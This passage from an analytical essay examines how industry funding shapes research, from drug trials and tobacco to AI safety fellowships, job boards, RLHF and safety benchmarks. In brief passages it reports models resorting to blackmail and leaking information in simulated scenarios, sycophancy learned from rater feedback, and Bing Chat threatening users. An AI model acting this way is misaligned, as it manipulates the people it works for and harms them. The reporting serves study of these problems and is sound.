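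Part of the gap may be innocent, because companies drop most unpromising drugs early and the ones that reach large trials are more likely to work. But this can't explain why companies also get favourable results when they test their drugs against each other's. Heres and colleagues (2006) found that 90% of trials directly comparing newer antipsychotics favoured the sponsor's product, so different companies' trials ranked the same drugs in contradictory orders.

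### Energy

University energy centres advise governments on which fuels to support, and some take money from gas companies. *Favourability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centres* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022) used software to rate the tone of more than a million sentences from about 1,700 reports by energy centres. Centres with fossil-fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy. Centres less dependent on such funding were more neutral about gas and more favourable towards solar and hydroelectric power.

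This is evidence of a funding effect on how researchers present their conclusions, but it is weaker than the evidence from medicine. The software rates only tone, and a favourable sentence about gas may be correct. The comparison also does not show whether gas companies influenced the centres they paid or chose centres that already favoured gas. In the second case, the money could still increase the number of favourable reports without changing any researcher's mind.

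### Evidence on research agendas

*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018) reviewed 36 studies across several industries and provides the broadest evidence on how sponsorship affects which topics are researched. Nineteen of the studies compared the topics of research with different sponsors and showed that companies tend to favour work on products and activities that can be sold. Seven used internal company documents to describe how industries had redirected whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and political positions. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who generally knew that sponsorship could affect their choice of topic.

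The nineteen comparisons are the most relevant to AI because they don't depend on finding a secret plan. A drug company naturally studies drugs more than exercise, and each of its studies may be unobjectionable, but exercise is neglected if nobody else funds research on it. Such comparisons can't show how much research is missing, because there is no agreed list of the questions researchers in a field should have asked.

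Much of the research on industry influence comes from overlapping groups of people. Bero, for example, studied tobacco and worked on both the Cochrane review and Fabbri's review. Her tobacco research had support from the American Cancer Society and a Californian programme on tobacco-related disease, neither of which is neutral about smoking. Scholars who study bias also have funders and convictions, although the company documents and the pooled trial results don't depend on Bero's judgement alone.

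### The Grey Hoodie Project

Abdalla and Abdalla examined whether technology companies influence universities as tobacco companies did. They named their study after Project Whitecoat, the tobacco industry's effort to recruit sympathetic scientists. They searched the websites of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI.

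| Professors at the four universities | Total | Company funding | No company funding | Unknown | Share funded, excluding unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 49 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships, consulting and company-funded study, the share of professors with a financial tie rose to 84% among all those with enough information. Among those who had written on ethics, it rose to 97% (32 of 33).

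These percentages leave out everyone whose website gave too little information. Counting them as unfunded would cut the share with direct company funding to 29% of all professors and 39% of the ethics group. Professors may be more likely to mention a Google award than to say they never had one, which would push the published percentages up. But Abdalla and Abdalla assumed that a professor whose full CV listed no company grant had none, so they may have missed some grants.

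The figures also don't suggest that companies singled out critics of AI for funding, since professors who wrote about ethics received company money at the same rate as AI professors in general. Those four universities are among the richest and most prominent in the field, and Abdalla and Abdalla say their results don't extend to all academics.

The study's biggest limitation is that it did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. It counts how many had ties to companies, so it can't show a funding effect or an agenda effect. Abdalla and Abdalla argue from the history of other industries that such ties influence research whether or not anyone intends it. They also cite a Reuters report that Google told its scientists in internal documents to "strike a positive tone". This is more direct evidence, but it concerns the company's own staff. The tobacco comparison may have made people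 pay attention, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence. Abdalla and Abdalla admit that they chose it partly for its emotional force, because early readers had been defensive about their funding.

### What technology companies have done with their data

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies affect particular studies. It is mostly about social media, and it argues from examples rather than a systematic count. Cailin O'Connor is also one of the philosophers behind the open letter on disclosure.

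For example, Meta accepted p-values up to 0.1 in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. Researchers use p-values to judge whether a result could be due to chance, and a lower value means stronger evidence of an effect. In a study of the 2020 US election, Meta and academic researchers found that people who left Facebook voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of outcomes they had tested raised the value to 0.076, and they treated the result as not significant. The result would have counted as significant under the well-being study's threshold. The correction was sound practice, so the well-being study's more lenient threshold needs justification.

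During the period covered by the election research, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on its platforms. Academics outside Meta could not have spotted this problem, and reviewers could not take the measures into account because the published paper didn't mention them. In an earlier project, academics waited almost two years for data from Meta and had already written several papers when they learned that nearly half of the users with an identified political preference were missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate, but the academics had no other data to check Meta's against.

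Companies can influence what researchers study by choosing which data to release. Social media platforms have given academics much more data on users' behaviour than on their own algorithms. As a result, Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue, research has concentrated on users' behaviour and made users seem more responsible for misinformation and polarisation than they may be. They compare this with Coca-Cola's support for research on exercise and obesity. A scholar could publish an honest, well-designed study of why people share false stories without having the data to examine what the platform chose to show those people.

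Bak-Coleman and colleagues offer suggestive but rough evidence on disclosure. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its funding or fellowships, while a database search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company's money. This compares people with papers, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant. But the team also found academics who stated their industry funding and then declared no competing interests.

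### How far AI resembles tobacco

Tobacco companies needed the public to doubt that their product was dangerous, whereas several AI developers say openly that theirs might be. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A company that says this has little reason to pay scientists to deny that AI could be catastrophic. It may still want reassuring findings about the model it currently sells, or about less severe harms that could lead to lawsuits.

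Other people connected with the industry argue that the evidence is too limited to justify strict rules. Casper and colleagues put similar statements from recent AI debates next to a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965 and a sceptic's paper on climate change from 1990, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages are hard to tell apart. But people ask for more evidence about false alarms as well as real dangers, so the similar wording doesn't show that today's sceptics are wrong or insincere. Regulators still need some way to get the evidence, since an industry can call for research indefinitely while controlling the means to do it.

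Safety research can also improve an AI system far more than it could improve a cigarette. When researchers find that a model helps users plan a crime, the developer can retrain it, and customers may prefer the result. Cigarettes are harder to make safe because burning tobacco is harmful in itself. This was less obvious when the US National Cancer Institute invited cigarette makers to help plan a programme to develop a safer cigarette, assuming that the companies wanted one. Filters came to be seen as progress, although they did little to solve the problem. AI developers could likewise draw attention to the harms they have learned to reduce and say less about those they haven't, even if every improvement they report is real.

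Medicine is therefore a closer comparison than tobacco. Drug companies usually sell something useful, need to know whether it is safe, and employ capable scientists, yet their studies still favour their products. The effect may be larger or smaller in AI, where nobody has compared developers' safety findings with independent ones on a similar scale. Drug regulators also examine trial data before a medicine goes on sale, a check that American AI developers don't face.

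Outsiders studying AI have less access to evidence than the scientists who exposed the harms of tobacco and lead. Epidemiologists linked smoking to cancer by questioning patients and following smokers over time, and Patterson could collect sea water and ice without the Ethyl Corporation's permission. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the most advanced AI research has moved into private laboratories that have the data, computing power and engineers. Outsiders can examine downloadable models and test commercial ones through a subscription, but they depend on the company for anything else. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, so other researchers could not learn from the incident.

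The tobacco companies' intentions became clear only when whistleblowers and lawsuits exposed millions of internal documents, some more than 40 years old. No comparable archive exists for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that these companies intend to distort research. The lack of an archive is weak evidence of innocence, since an outsider looking at the Council for Tobacco Research in 1980 would have seen distinguished scientists reviewing each other's grant applications.

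## How funding can shift a field when every researcher is honest

A company can bias a whole field by choosing whom to pay, even if no researcher changes her mind. Through this selection effect, the balance of opinion shifts because of who wins grants and jobs. Researchers who take company money often tell critics that they held their views before anyone paid them, and many of them are right. Rules on conflicts of interest do little about the selection effect, because they protect the judgement of one researcher at a time.

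### The heart drugs

The best-known example comes from cardiology. Irregular heartbeats (arrhythmias) set off most heart attacks, so doctors hoped that suppressing arrhythmias with drugs would prevent the attacks. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) traces how this hope became standard practice. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by how many of them died. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, were more enthusiastic and judged a drug by whether it suppressed arrhythmias. Their method gave an answer within weeks, while Lown's took years and cost far more.

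Drug companies approached researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When manufacturers held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should assess the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths would be too expensive, and another that Lown's way of grading patients was unsuitable for research. Researchers who disagreed attended but gave no talks. The enthusiasts had generous funding, so they published a great deal, and went on to write textbooks and sit on the agency's advisory panels. By 1986 even some researchers without company money were using arrhythmia suppression as their measure. In 1989, a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

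Holman and Bruner blame selection more than corruption. Morganroth recommended the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry, and many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs' danger. But this doesn't rule out ordinary bias, because Morganroth might have changed his mind if he had had less to lose. Winkle also had company money at first, but the companies cancelled his contracts after he identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. That removed a sceptic from the funded group, which is selection, but it also showed other researchers that they could lose funding over a bad result.

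### The model, step by step

Holman and Bruner studied selection alone by simulating scientists whose beliefs money cannot sway. They started from a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which a group of scientists compares treatment A, which works 50% of the time, with treatment B, which works 45% of the time. In the heart case, A would be giving no drug and B would be giving one. In each round, every scientist tests the treatment she thinks is better and shares her results with her contacts. They all then revise their beliefs using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

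Holman and Bruner made three changes to this model, using communities of 20 scientists:

- Scientists differ in productivity, and each starts with somewhere between 50 and 100 trials per round.
- They also differ in method. Each has her own success rates for A and B, scattered at random around the true ones, because researchers can test the same drug and count different things as success.
- In each round there is a 2% chance that one scientist leaves and a newcomer replaces her. The newcomer's beliefs are random, but she learns her method from someone already in the community. The more trials a scientist runs, the more likely the newcomer is to learn from her.

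A company that sells B then begins funding every scientist whose method overstates B's success rate by more than three percentage points, meaning those who would see B work more than 48% of the time. The grant pays for 20 or 100 extra trials per round, depending on the simulation, and changes nothing else about the recipient. If everyone runs 75 trials and one scientist receives money for 100 more, her chance of training the next newcomer rises from about 5% to 11%, and her results also have more influence on her contacts.

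Even modest grants made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger grants made it less likely still. When everyone used the same method, the company had no effect because it had nobody to select. But communities with varied methods often chose the worse treatment even without the company, so its money worsened an existing problem.

Independent funding made things worse when it rewarded productivity alone. Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their model that supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials. A scientist who could run 60 trials by herself but 80 with a company grant then received public money too, so the public funder favoured the same people as the company. When the funder ignored company-paid trials when it judged applicants, its money made the community significantly more accurate. Many company-funded researchers in the heart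 case also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

The simulation shows that selection can bias a field without corrupting anyone, but not how often this happens or how fast. Its scientists accept one another's results without question and never switch methods, whereas real scientists argue about whether a measure is any good. Lown, for example, raised his doubts at the start, and a trial settled the matter, but only after a decade of harm.

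### A worked example

A small funding advantage can quickly change the balance of a field even if no researcher changes her mind. Suppose that two research programmes start with 100 researchers each. In every training cycle, each researcher in one programme trains one successor and then retires, while the other programme has more money and trains an average of 1.2 successors per researcher. After *n* cycles, the richer programme's share of the field is 1.2ⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + 1). After five cycles it has 249 researchers to the other's 100, or 71% of the field. After ten it has 619, or 86%.

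| Successors per researcher in the richer programme | Share after 5 cycles | Share after 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 56% | 62% |
| 1.1 | 62% | 72% |
| 1.2 | 71% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 98% |

Suppose an outside funder notices the imbalance after five cycles and pays for the smaller programme to train 1.2 successors per researcher too. The richer programme's share then stays at 71%. The smaller programme would have to train 1.44 successors per researcher to restore equality within another five cycles. If the funder instead rewards past success and raises the richer programme's rate to 1.32, that programme's share reaches 91% by the tenth cycle.

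The arithmetic would be the same if the larger programme grew because its methods were better, and its growth would then be progress. We can't distinguish the two cases by counting researchers. We need an independent test of the methods, such as the 1989 heart trial.

### True research that distracts

Companies can also choose which topics to support. *Industrial Distraction* (Freeborn and O'Connor, 2025) explains how accurate and often high-quality research can still mislead the public. Its main example is Coca-Cola, which funded and publicised research on exercise and obesity. Inactivity does contribute to obesity, but the research drew attention away from sugary drinks.

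Freeborn and O'Connor use a small probability model to show that this can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that people drink a lot of soda and, independently, an 80% chance that they are inactive. She believes that either cause alone would make a rise in obesity 80% likely, both together 90%, and neither 10%. Overall, she puts the chance of a rise at about 84%. She then reads sound research showing that inactivity matters more than she thought, and raises her figures to 90% for inactivity alone and 95% for both causes together. If her other beliefs stay the same, including the overall 84%, her figure for soda alone has to fall from 80% to 50%. It falls even though she has learned nothing new about soda, because she now attributes more of the obesity to inactivity.

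This result depends on holding the overall figure fixed. Otherwise, she could conclude that obesity was more likely to have risen than she had thought and keep her view of soda. The example is still realistic when people already know how common a harm is and disagree only about its cause. Her mistake comes from which evidence reached her, since nobody promoted equally good research on soda.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), by James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner, recounts that the tobacco industry likewise supported Wilhelm Hueper, a respected cancer researcher who linked asbestos to lung cancer. In nutrition research on heart disease, the sugar industry funded studies of dietary fat, while egg and dairy groups funded studies of sugar. Historians of the debate over fat and sugar found little evidence that the money directly affected the studies.

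Freeborn and O'Connor add that the public can get an equally lopsided picture by accident, because scientists' own values influence what they study. A donor who sincerely believes in the research she pays for could have the same effect.

### Evidence from social media research

Data on real researchers fit the model, though they don't prove it. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. It found that 49% of the papers had an author who had recently worked for one of these companies, taken its money or collaborated with its staff, though only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any such tie. The tenth of authors with the most company support accounted for 79% of it, measured in years of funding or collaboration.

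Almost all authors with six or more papers in the set had a tie, and so did about a third of the academic editors who handled the papers. Papers with ties received roughly twice as much attention as the rest, measured by citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents. They were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and scarce in research on how the platforms work.

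Holman and Bruner's model would predict this pattern, but there are other explanations. Companies may simply work with people who are already prominent, and some questions can't be studied without company data. Writing a paper with a company's employee also counts as a tie, and prolific authors are more likely to have done that. Bak-Coleman and colleagues leave the cause open. Settling it would require comparing what these researchers studied, and how, before and after their first tie.

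### Could donors have this effect on AI safety?

In 2026 a contributor to the effective altruism movement's online forum argued that donors could shift AI safety research in much the same way, without anyone planning it or acting in bad faith. Some of the movement's members became rich from shares in the AI companies they joined, such as Anthropic, and their donations may soon become the main source of funding for organisations that study and test those companies. The contributor assumes that these donors think alike because they work in the same professional setting, that they will fund work compatible with their employer's continued existence, and that the field will adapt to what they fund.

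Selection also requires real disagreement within a field, and AI safety has it. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with experts in 2023 and early 2024, found that they disagreed on many important questions. When asked about the field's mistakes, some mentioned its support for the leading AI companies, and others mentioned its calls for a pause in AI development. The field's full range of views may be wider, because the sample was small and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older organisation that several interviewees criticised.

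The evidence that Anthropic's donors think alike is so far circumstantial. The company's staff have the same colleagues and sources of information, often the same advisers on giving, and a common interest in the company's success. Anthropic also employs thousands of people, some of whom criticise its policies, just as some drug company employees give to critics of the drug industry. But the donors don't have to agree on everything to affect their combined giving, as long as most of them lean the same way.

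Hiring may matter more than any change in people's views after they join, because someone who thinks nobody should build advanced AI is unlikely to apply. In that case Anthropic's money would amplify views its staff already held, much as drug companies amplified Morganroth's. A good test would be to compare employees' gifts with those of equally wealthy donors who hold similar beliefs about AI but own no AI shares. If both groups supported the same organisations, shared beliefs would explain the gifts better than the professional setting would. However, most of the necessary records are private.

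What the donors will choose to fund is the least certain part of the argument, because few of the expected donations have arrived and nobody has analysed them. The groups with most to lose would be those that want Anthropic to slow down, stop or submit to outside control, such as the campaign group PauseAI. Most technical research would not be at risk of losing funding, because a company can keep selling its models while outsiders study interpretability or control, and it may benefit from the results. The donors' preferences would therefore probably affect policy and advocacy more than technical research.

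Donors may choose to fund critics anyway, or favour other work because it is better. The second possibility is especially hard to check in AI safety, which has no equivalent of the heart trial. The catastrophes that people in the field worry about most haven't happened, so grantmakers rely on the judgement of experts, many of whom work at AI companies or close to them.

The forum contributor predicted that organisations which recommend binding limits on developers would grow more slowly than the field as a whole over the next five years. But slow growth might only mean that their proposals were weak. A more informative test would have reviewers without industry ties rate grant proposals without knowing who had funded them. If donors from AI companies turned down proposals for binding limits more often than equally rated technical projects, this would be good evidence of selection.

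Government funding is growing, and foundations outside effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to support AI safety and governance. The forum contributor accepted that this could weaken the argument and proposed two tests. The worry would be justified if wealth from Anthropic shares supplied more than 40% of non-profit funding for AI safety within five years. It would be mistaken if sources outside the industry supplied more than 50% and the field's findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. Both tests could be met at once, for example if the split were 45% to 55% and the findings led to such limits.

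How other funders choose their grantees also matters, as the public funder in Holman and Bruner's simulation showed. Suppose a government agency ranks applicants by their publications, and some applicants could run large experiments only because a developer paid for the computing. The agency would then favor the researchers the developer had already chosen to support. To offset this, it would have to take into account the help each applicant had received.

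### Where new researchers train and work

The field is most likely to adapt through training programmes, because newcomers learn their mentors' methods there. Critics say that these programmes and the field's job boards mainly supply AI developers with staff. The figures support this for at least one programme, which a developer runs.

Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into its fellowship since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on questions that match the company's research priorities. Its researchers pitch projects, and fellows choose among them and develop them with their mentors. More than 65% have published work from the fellowship, and more than 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. The company says it has also helped many more move to safety jobs elsewhere, but gives no number.

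This resembles the newcomers' training in Holman and Bruner's model, including the boost to productivity. Anthropic provides each fellow with about $15,000 a month for computing, while MATS, the largely donor-funded training programme, offers $2,000 a week. But the fellows' work isn't always favourable to the industry. One project put 16 leading models in simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail. Another produced a quick defence against attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which Anthropic added to its protections. Both projects could be good science and still be work that a developer was happy to fund.

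The fellowship has also expanded beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers service notice, now lists tracks in machine learning systems and performance and in reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward. These skills can help make models more capable as well as safer.

MATS is harder to assess. Its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants since late 2021 and says that 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. It lists employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not how many alumni went to each. MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025, but only 123 replied, and the survey's category for leading AI companies is not clearly defined and overlaps with its category for safety organisations. In an earlier survey, MATS listed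 two alumni at Anthropic who worked at least partly on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

A MATS graduate can learn a developer's approach without working for one. MATS (2026) advertises mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as from independent groups such as Redwood Research. Marius Hobbhahn trained under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and then founded Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests developers' models. He says that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. The programme also supplies people to check the industry, though some of them learned their methods from the industry's employees.

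Job boards point applicants towards AI developers partly because developers have many vacancies. In August 2026 the job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, listed 39 roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, compared with six at Coefficient Giving. It included only safety, policy and security jobs at the two companies. The board has also become more focused on AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change.

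Critics have asked 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at the leading AI companies on its job board. Its staff replied that a listing is not an endorsement, and that working at such a company, even outside safety, can be the best step for some readers. After criticism of OpenAI's conduct, they limited OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Many applicants would probably have found Anthropic without the board, so the number of listings doesn't measure how many people the board sends there.

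Employers' choices will matter more as programmes produce more graduates than there are jobs. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026, about twice the number of people the LessWrong tally found working in the whole field in 2025. If both figures are roughly right, most graduates won't find a post soon, and the organisations that are hiring will decide which of them stay in the field. Developers would have a large say in this even if every training programme were independent.

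Nobody has published the figures needed to measure the effect. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* introduces a dataset of more than 600 alumni but treats which programmes feed which companies as an open question. MATS could run a stronger test with its own records. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and it scored those who passed an initial screening before making about 120 offers. It could compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, looking at their employers and research topics a few years later. It could also check whether fellows with mentors at AI developers chose different topics from equally qualified fellows with independent mentors. If these comparisons showed little difference, the claim that newcomers take on the industry's approach would be much weaker.

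## Which safety problems it pays a company to study

A developer can fund honest and useful safety research and still neglect the problems that matter most to everyone else. The private return on a safety measure is the part of its benefit that goes to the company paying for it. The rest goes to other people, mainly those the company's systems would otherwise have harmed. A company that cares only about profit will weigh the cost against the private return alone.

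Suppose a developer is considering two safety methods. It bears 5% of any harm its systems cause, through lawsuits and lost customers.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 10 |
| Harm prevented | 100 | 20 |
| Part of that harm the developer would have borne | 5 | 1 |
| Extra revenue | 0 | 15 |
| Developer's gain or loss | −5 | +6 |

The developer funds Y instead of X, although X would prevent five times as much harm. Even if the extra revenue counts as a benefit to society, Y is worth 25 after costs, compared with 90 for X. The research on Y may be excellent, and the developer can truthfully say that this research makes its models safer.

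### Liability, reputation and regulation

Stricter liability raises the private return on X by making the developer pay for more of the harm. X breaks even once the developer bears 10% of the harm. It becomes more profitable than Y at about 19%, the relevant threshold if the developer has only one team to assign. But a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits gives it little extra reason to prevent a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets.

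Liability can also discourage research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examines what leading developers stand to gain or lose from 11 kinds of safety research. In one kind, researchers train simple models, called "model organisms", to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the problem. Companies may avoid this work because a court is more likely to find them negligent if they demonstrably knew that their products might be unsafe.

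A good reputation attracts customers and staff, so a company gains more from preventing harms that the public notices and can trace to it. Microsoft's reputation, for example, suffered when Bing Chat threatened users. But if AI agents from several companies interact and cause damage, outsiders may not be able to tell whose agent was at fault, in which case no single company gains much by preventing the damage.

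Regulators can make X worthwhile without changing who bears the harm. The developer loses 5 on X, so a fine above 5 for skipping it would be enough if it were certain to be imposed. If the regulator caught only half of offenders, the fine would have to exceed 10. Privacy law has already encouraged research on unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model, because people in the EU have a right to have their data erased. The prospect of new rules can instead discourage research. Governments might demand explanations of AI decisions once interpretability research made them possible, and companies may not want to hasten that.

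Some safety methods would also reduce revenue. An agent that manages a supply chain has to plan ahead and pursue its goals persistently, and a method that stopped it from seeking power might make it worse at both. The developer would then need a large private return from somewhere else to justify the research.

Developers also have motives besides profit. The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all wanted to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Delaney and colleagues left these motives out of their analysis because it was unclear which topics they would lead the companies to study, and because profit may matter more as the sums at stake grow.

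### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety method and turned out to have a very high private return. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described a way to train a system towards a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. A separate model was trained to predict their choices, and the system was then trained to behave in ways that model rated highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. The method mattered for safety because a powerful system with a badly specified goal might follow that goal to the letter and do something its makers did not intend.

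OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and published the results in 2022. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, so it might respond to a question with more questions. Paid raters wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a new version, InstructGPT, to give the kind of answers they preferred. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT also made up facts less often and was slightly less toxic, but it was no less biased.

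The safety gains were modest, but the commercial gain was enormous, because human feedback had done more to please users than making the model a hundred times larger. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues credit applied alignment research with helping to make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent.

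Critics within AI safety argue that training models with human feedback did more harm than good. In their view, it turned an awkward research model into a popular product, which drew in investment and rivals and left less time to solve the harder problems. Christiano defended the work in a January 2023 essay, arguing that the simplest plausible ways to align a system rely on people judging its actions, so researchers had to get a basic version working before they could study how it fails. He thought the effect on the pace of AI was small, and that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change. But he rejected the idea that all progress on human feedback is progress on alignment.

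Much of this dispute depends on how soon companies would have developed the method without safety researchers. If they would have done so within a year or two because it sold products, the researchers did little to speed up the race, but they also deserve little credit for the safer chatbots. The remaining benefit of their work would be the later research that builds on the method, such as attempts to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. The question is unlikely to be settled, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the 2017 paper.

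Commercial and safety interests in human feedback also diverge in places. Raters often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so models trained on their choices learn to flatter. Customers may like the flattery too, which gives the company less reason to fix it. People also can't reliably rate an answer they don't understand, a problem that grows as models improve. Proposed remedies include having two models debate in front of a human judge. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the versions of human feedback that already worked, because debate and similar ideas might need years of research before they were useful.

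### Safety benchmarks that track capability

If the same training makes a model both safer and more useful, a company can present a better product as safety progress. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues defined the term as presenting improvements in general capability as advances in safety. They tested how easily this could happen with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

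They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning on the same scale. They then used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one reverses the other.

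| What the benchmark tests (a higher score is safer) | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Hard science questions used to study supervision of advanced AI | GPQA | 78% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | HarmBench | −31% |
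| Avoiding social stereotypes in ambiguous cases | BBQ Ambiguous | −37% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at about 68% on average, so the first four benchmarks in the table look much like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. A company that simply trained a larger model would score better on these benchmarks and could announce that the model had become more truthful or ethical.

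Companies already have strong commercial reasons to build more capable models, so a safety property that improves with capability will probably improve without help from donors or safety teams. Sycophancy and weapons knowledge increased as models became more capable, so somebody has to work deliberately on reducing them.

Ren and colleagues give several reasons why researchers label capability work as safety. Companies want to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure. The problem isn't confined to industry, since grant applicants also describe their work in terms that appeal to safety funders. People also tend to accept whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher produces as safety research. Warnings from a benchmark's creators may not prevent the mislabeling. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers only as a comparison for the ambiguous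 ones, yet Google DeepMind reported scores on the clear questions as a safety measure.

A benchmark can be useful despite a high correlation. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer in that respect, whatever the reason. The correlations also compare different models, so they don't show whether a technique makes one model safer. For example, the Brier score combines accuracy with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, while a measure of calibration error alone had only 20.1%. The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare two techniques on the same model.

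The case against GPQA is also weaker than the table suggests. Researchers who study supervision need questions that most people can't answer, and more capable models will naturally do better on them. The researchers use these questions to test whether a supervision method helps people get reliable answers from the model, which the correlation doesn't measure. Ren and colleagues also call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research, a much larger claim than their correlations support.

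### Later research on benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by independent researchers, suggests that how a test is scored can matter as much as its subject. The researchers ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The official R-Judge score correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records that models labelled safe correlated at only 0.16.

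R-Judge's official score also rewards a model that labels every record "unsafe" without assessing it. If a fraction *p* of the records is unsafe, such a model scores 2*p* / (1 + *p*). In R-Judge *p* is 0.527, so the model would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results. A company that chose models by this score could prefer one that labels everything unsafe.

Small samples can also mislead. The 0.16 correlation was 0.85 in the first nine models Wang and colleagues tested, and an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks among seven models disappeared with 18. They also ran each model only once per benchmark and treat their analyses as exploratory. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their very high correlations are probably reliable, but a few more models might have changed the borderline ones. Both teams found that some safety properties worsen with capability.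 In the newer study, models that scored better on knowledge tests were more likely to resort to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios.

Benchmarks also suit companies because a developer can improve its score by training its model to refuse the prompts on a known list, though halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts, while two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. It also found that 166 mainly counted passes and failures, and only 36 distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones. Academics build tests like these too, because they are cheap and easy to repeat, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation.

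### What developers publish

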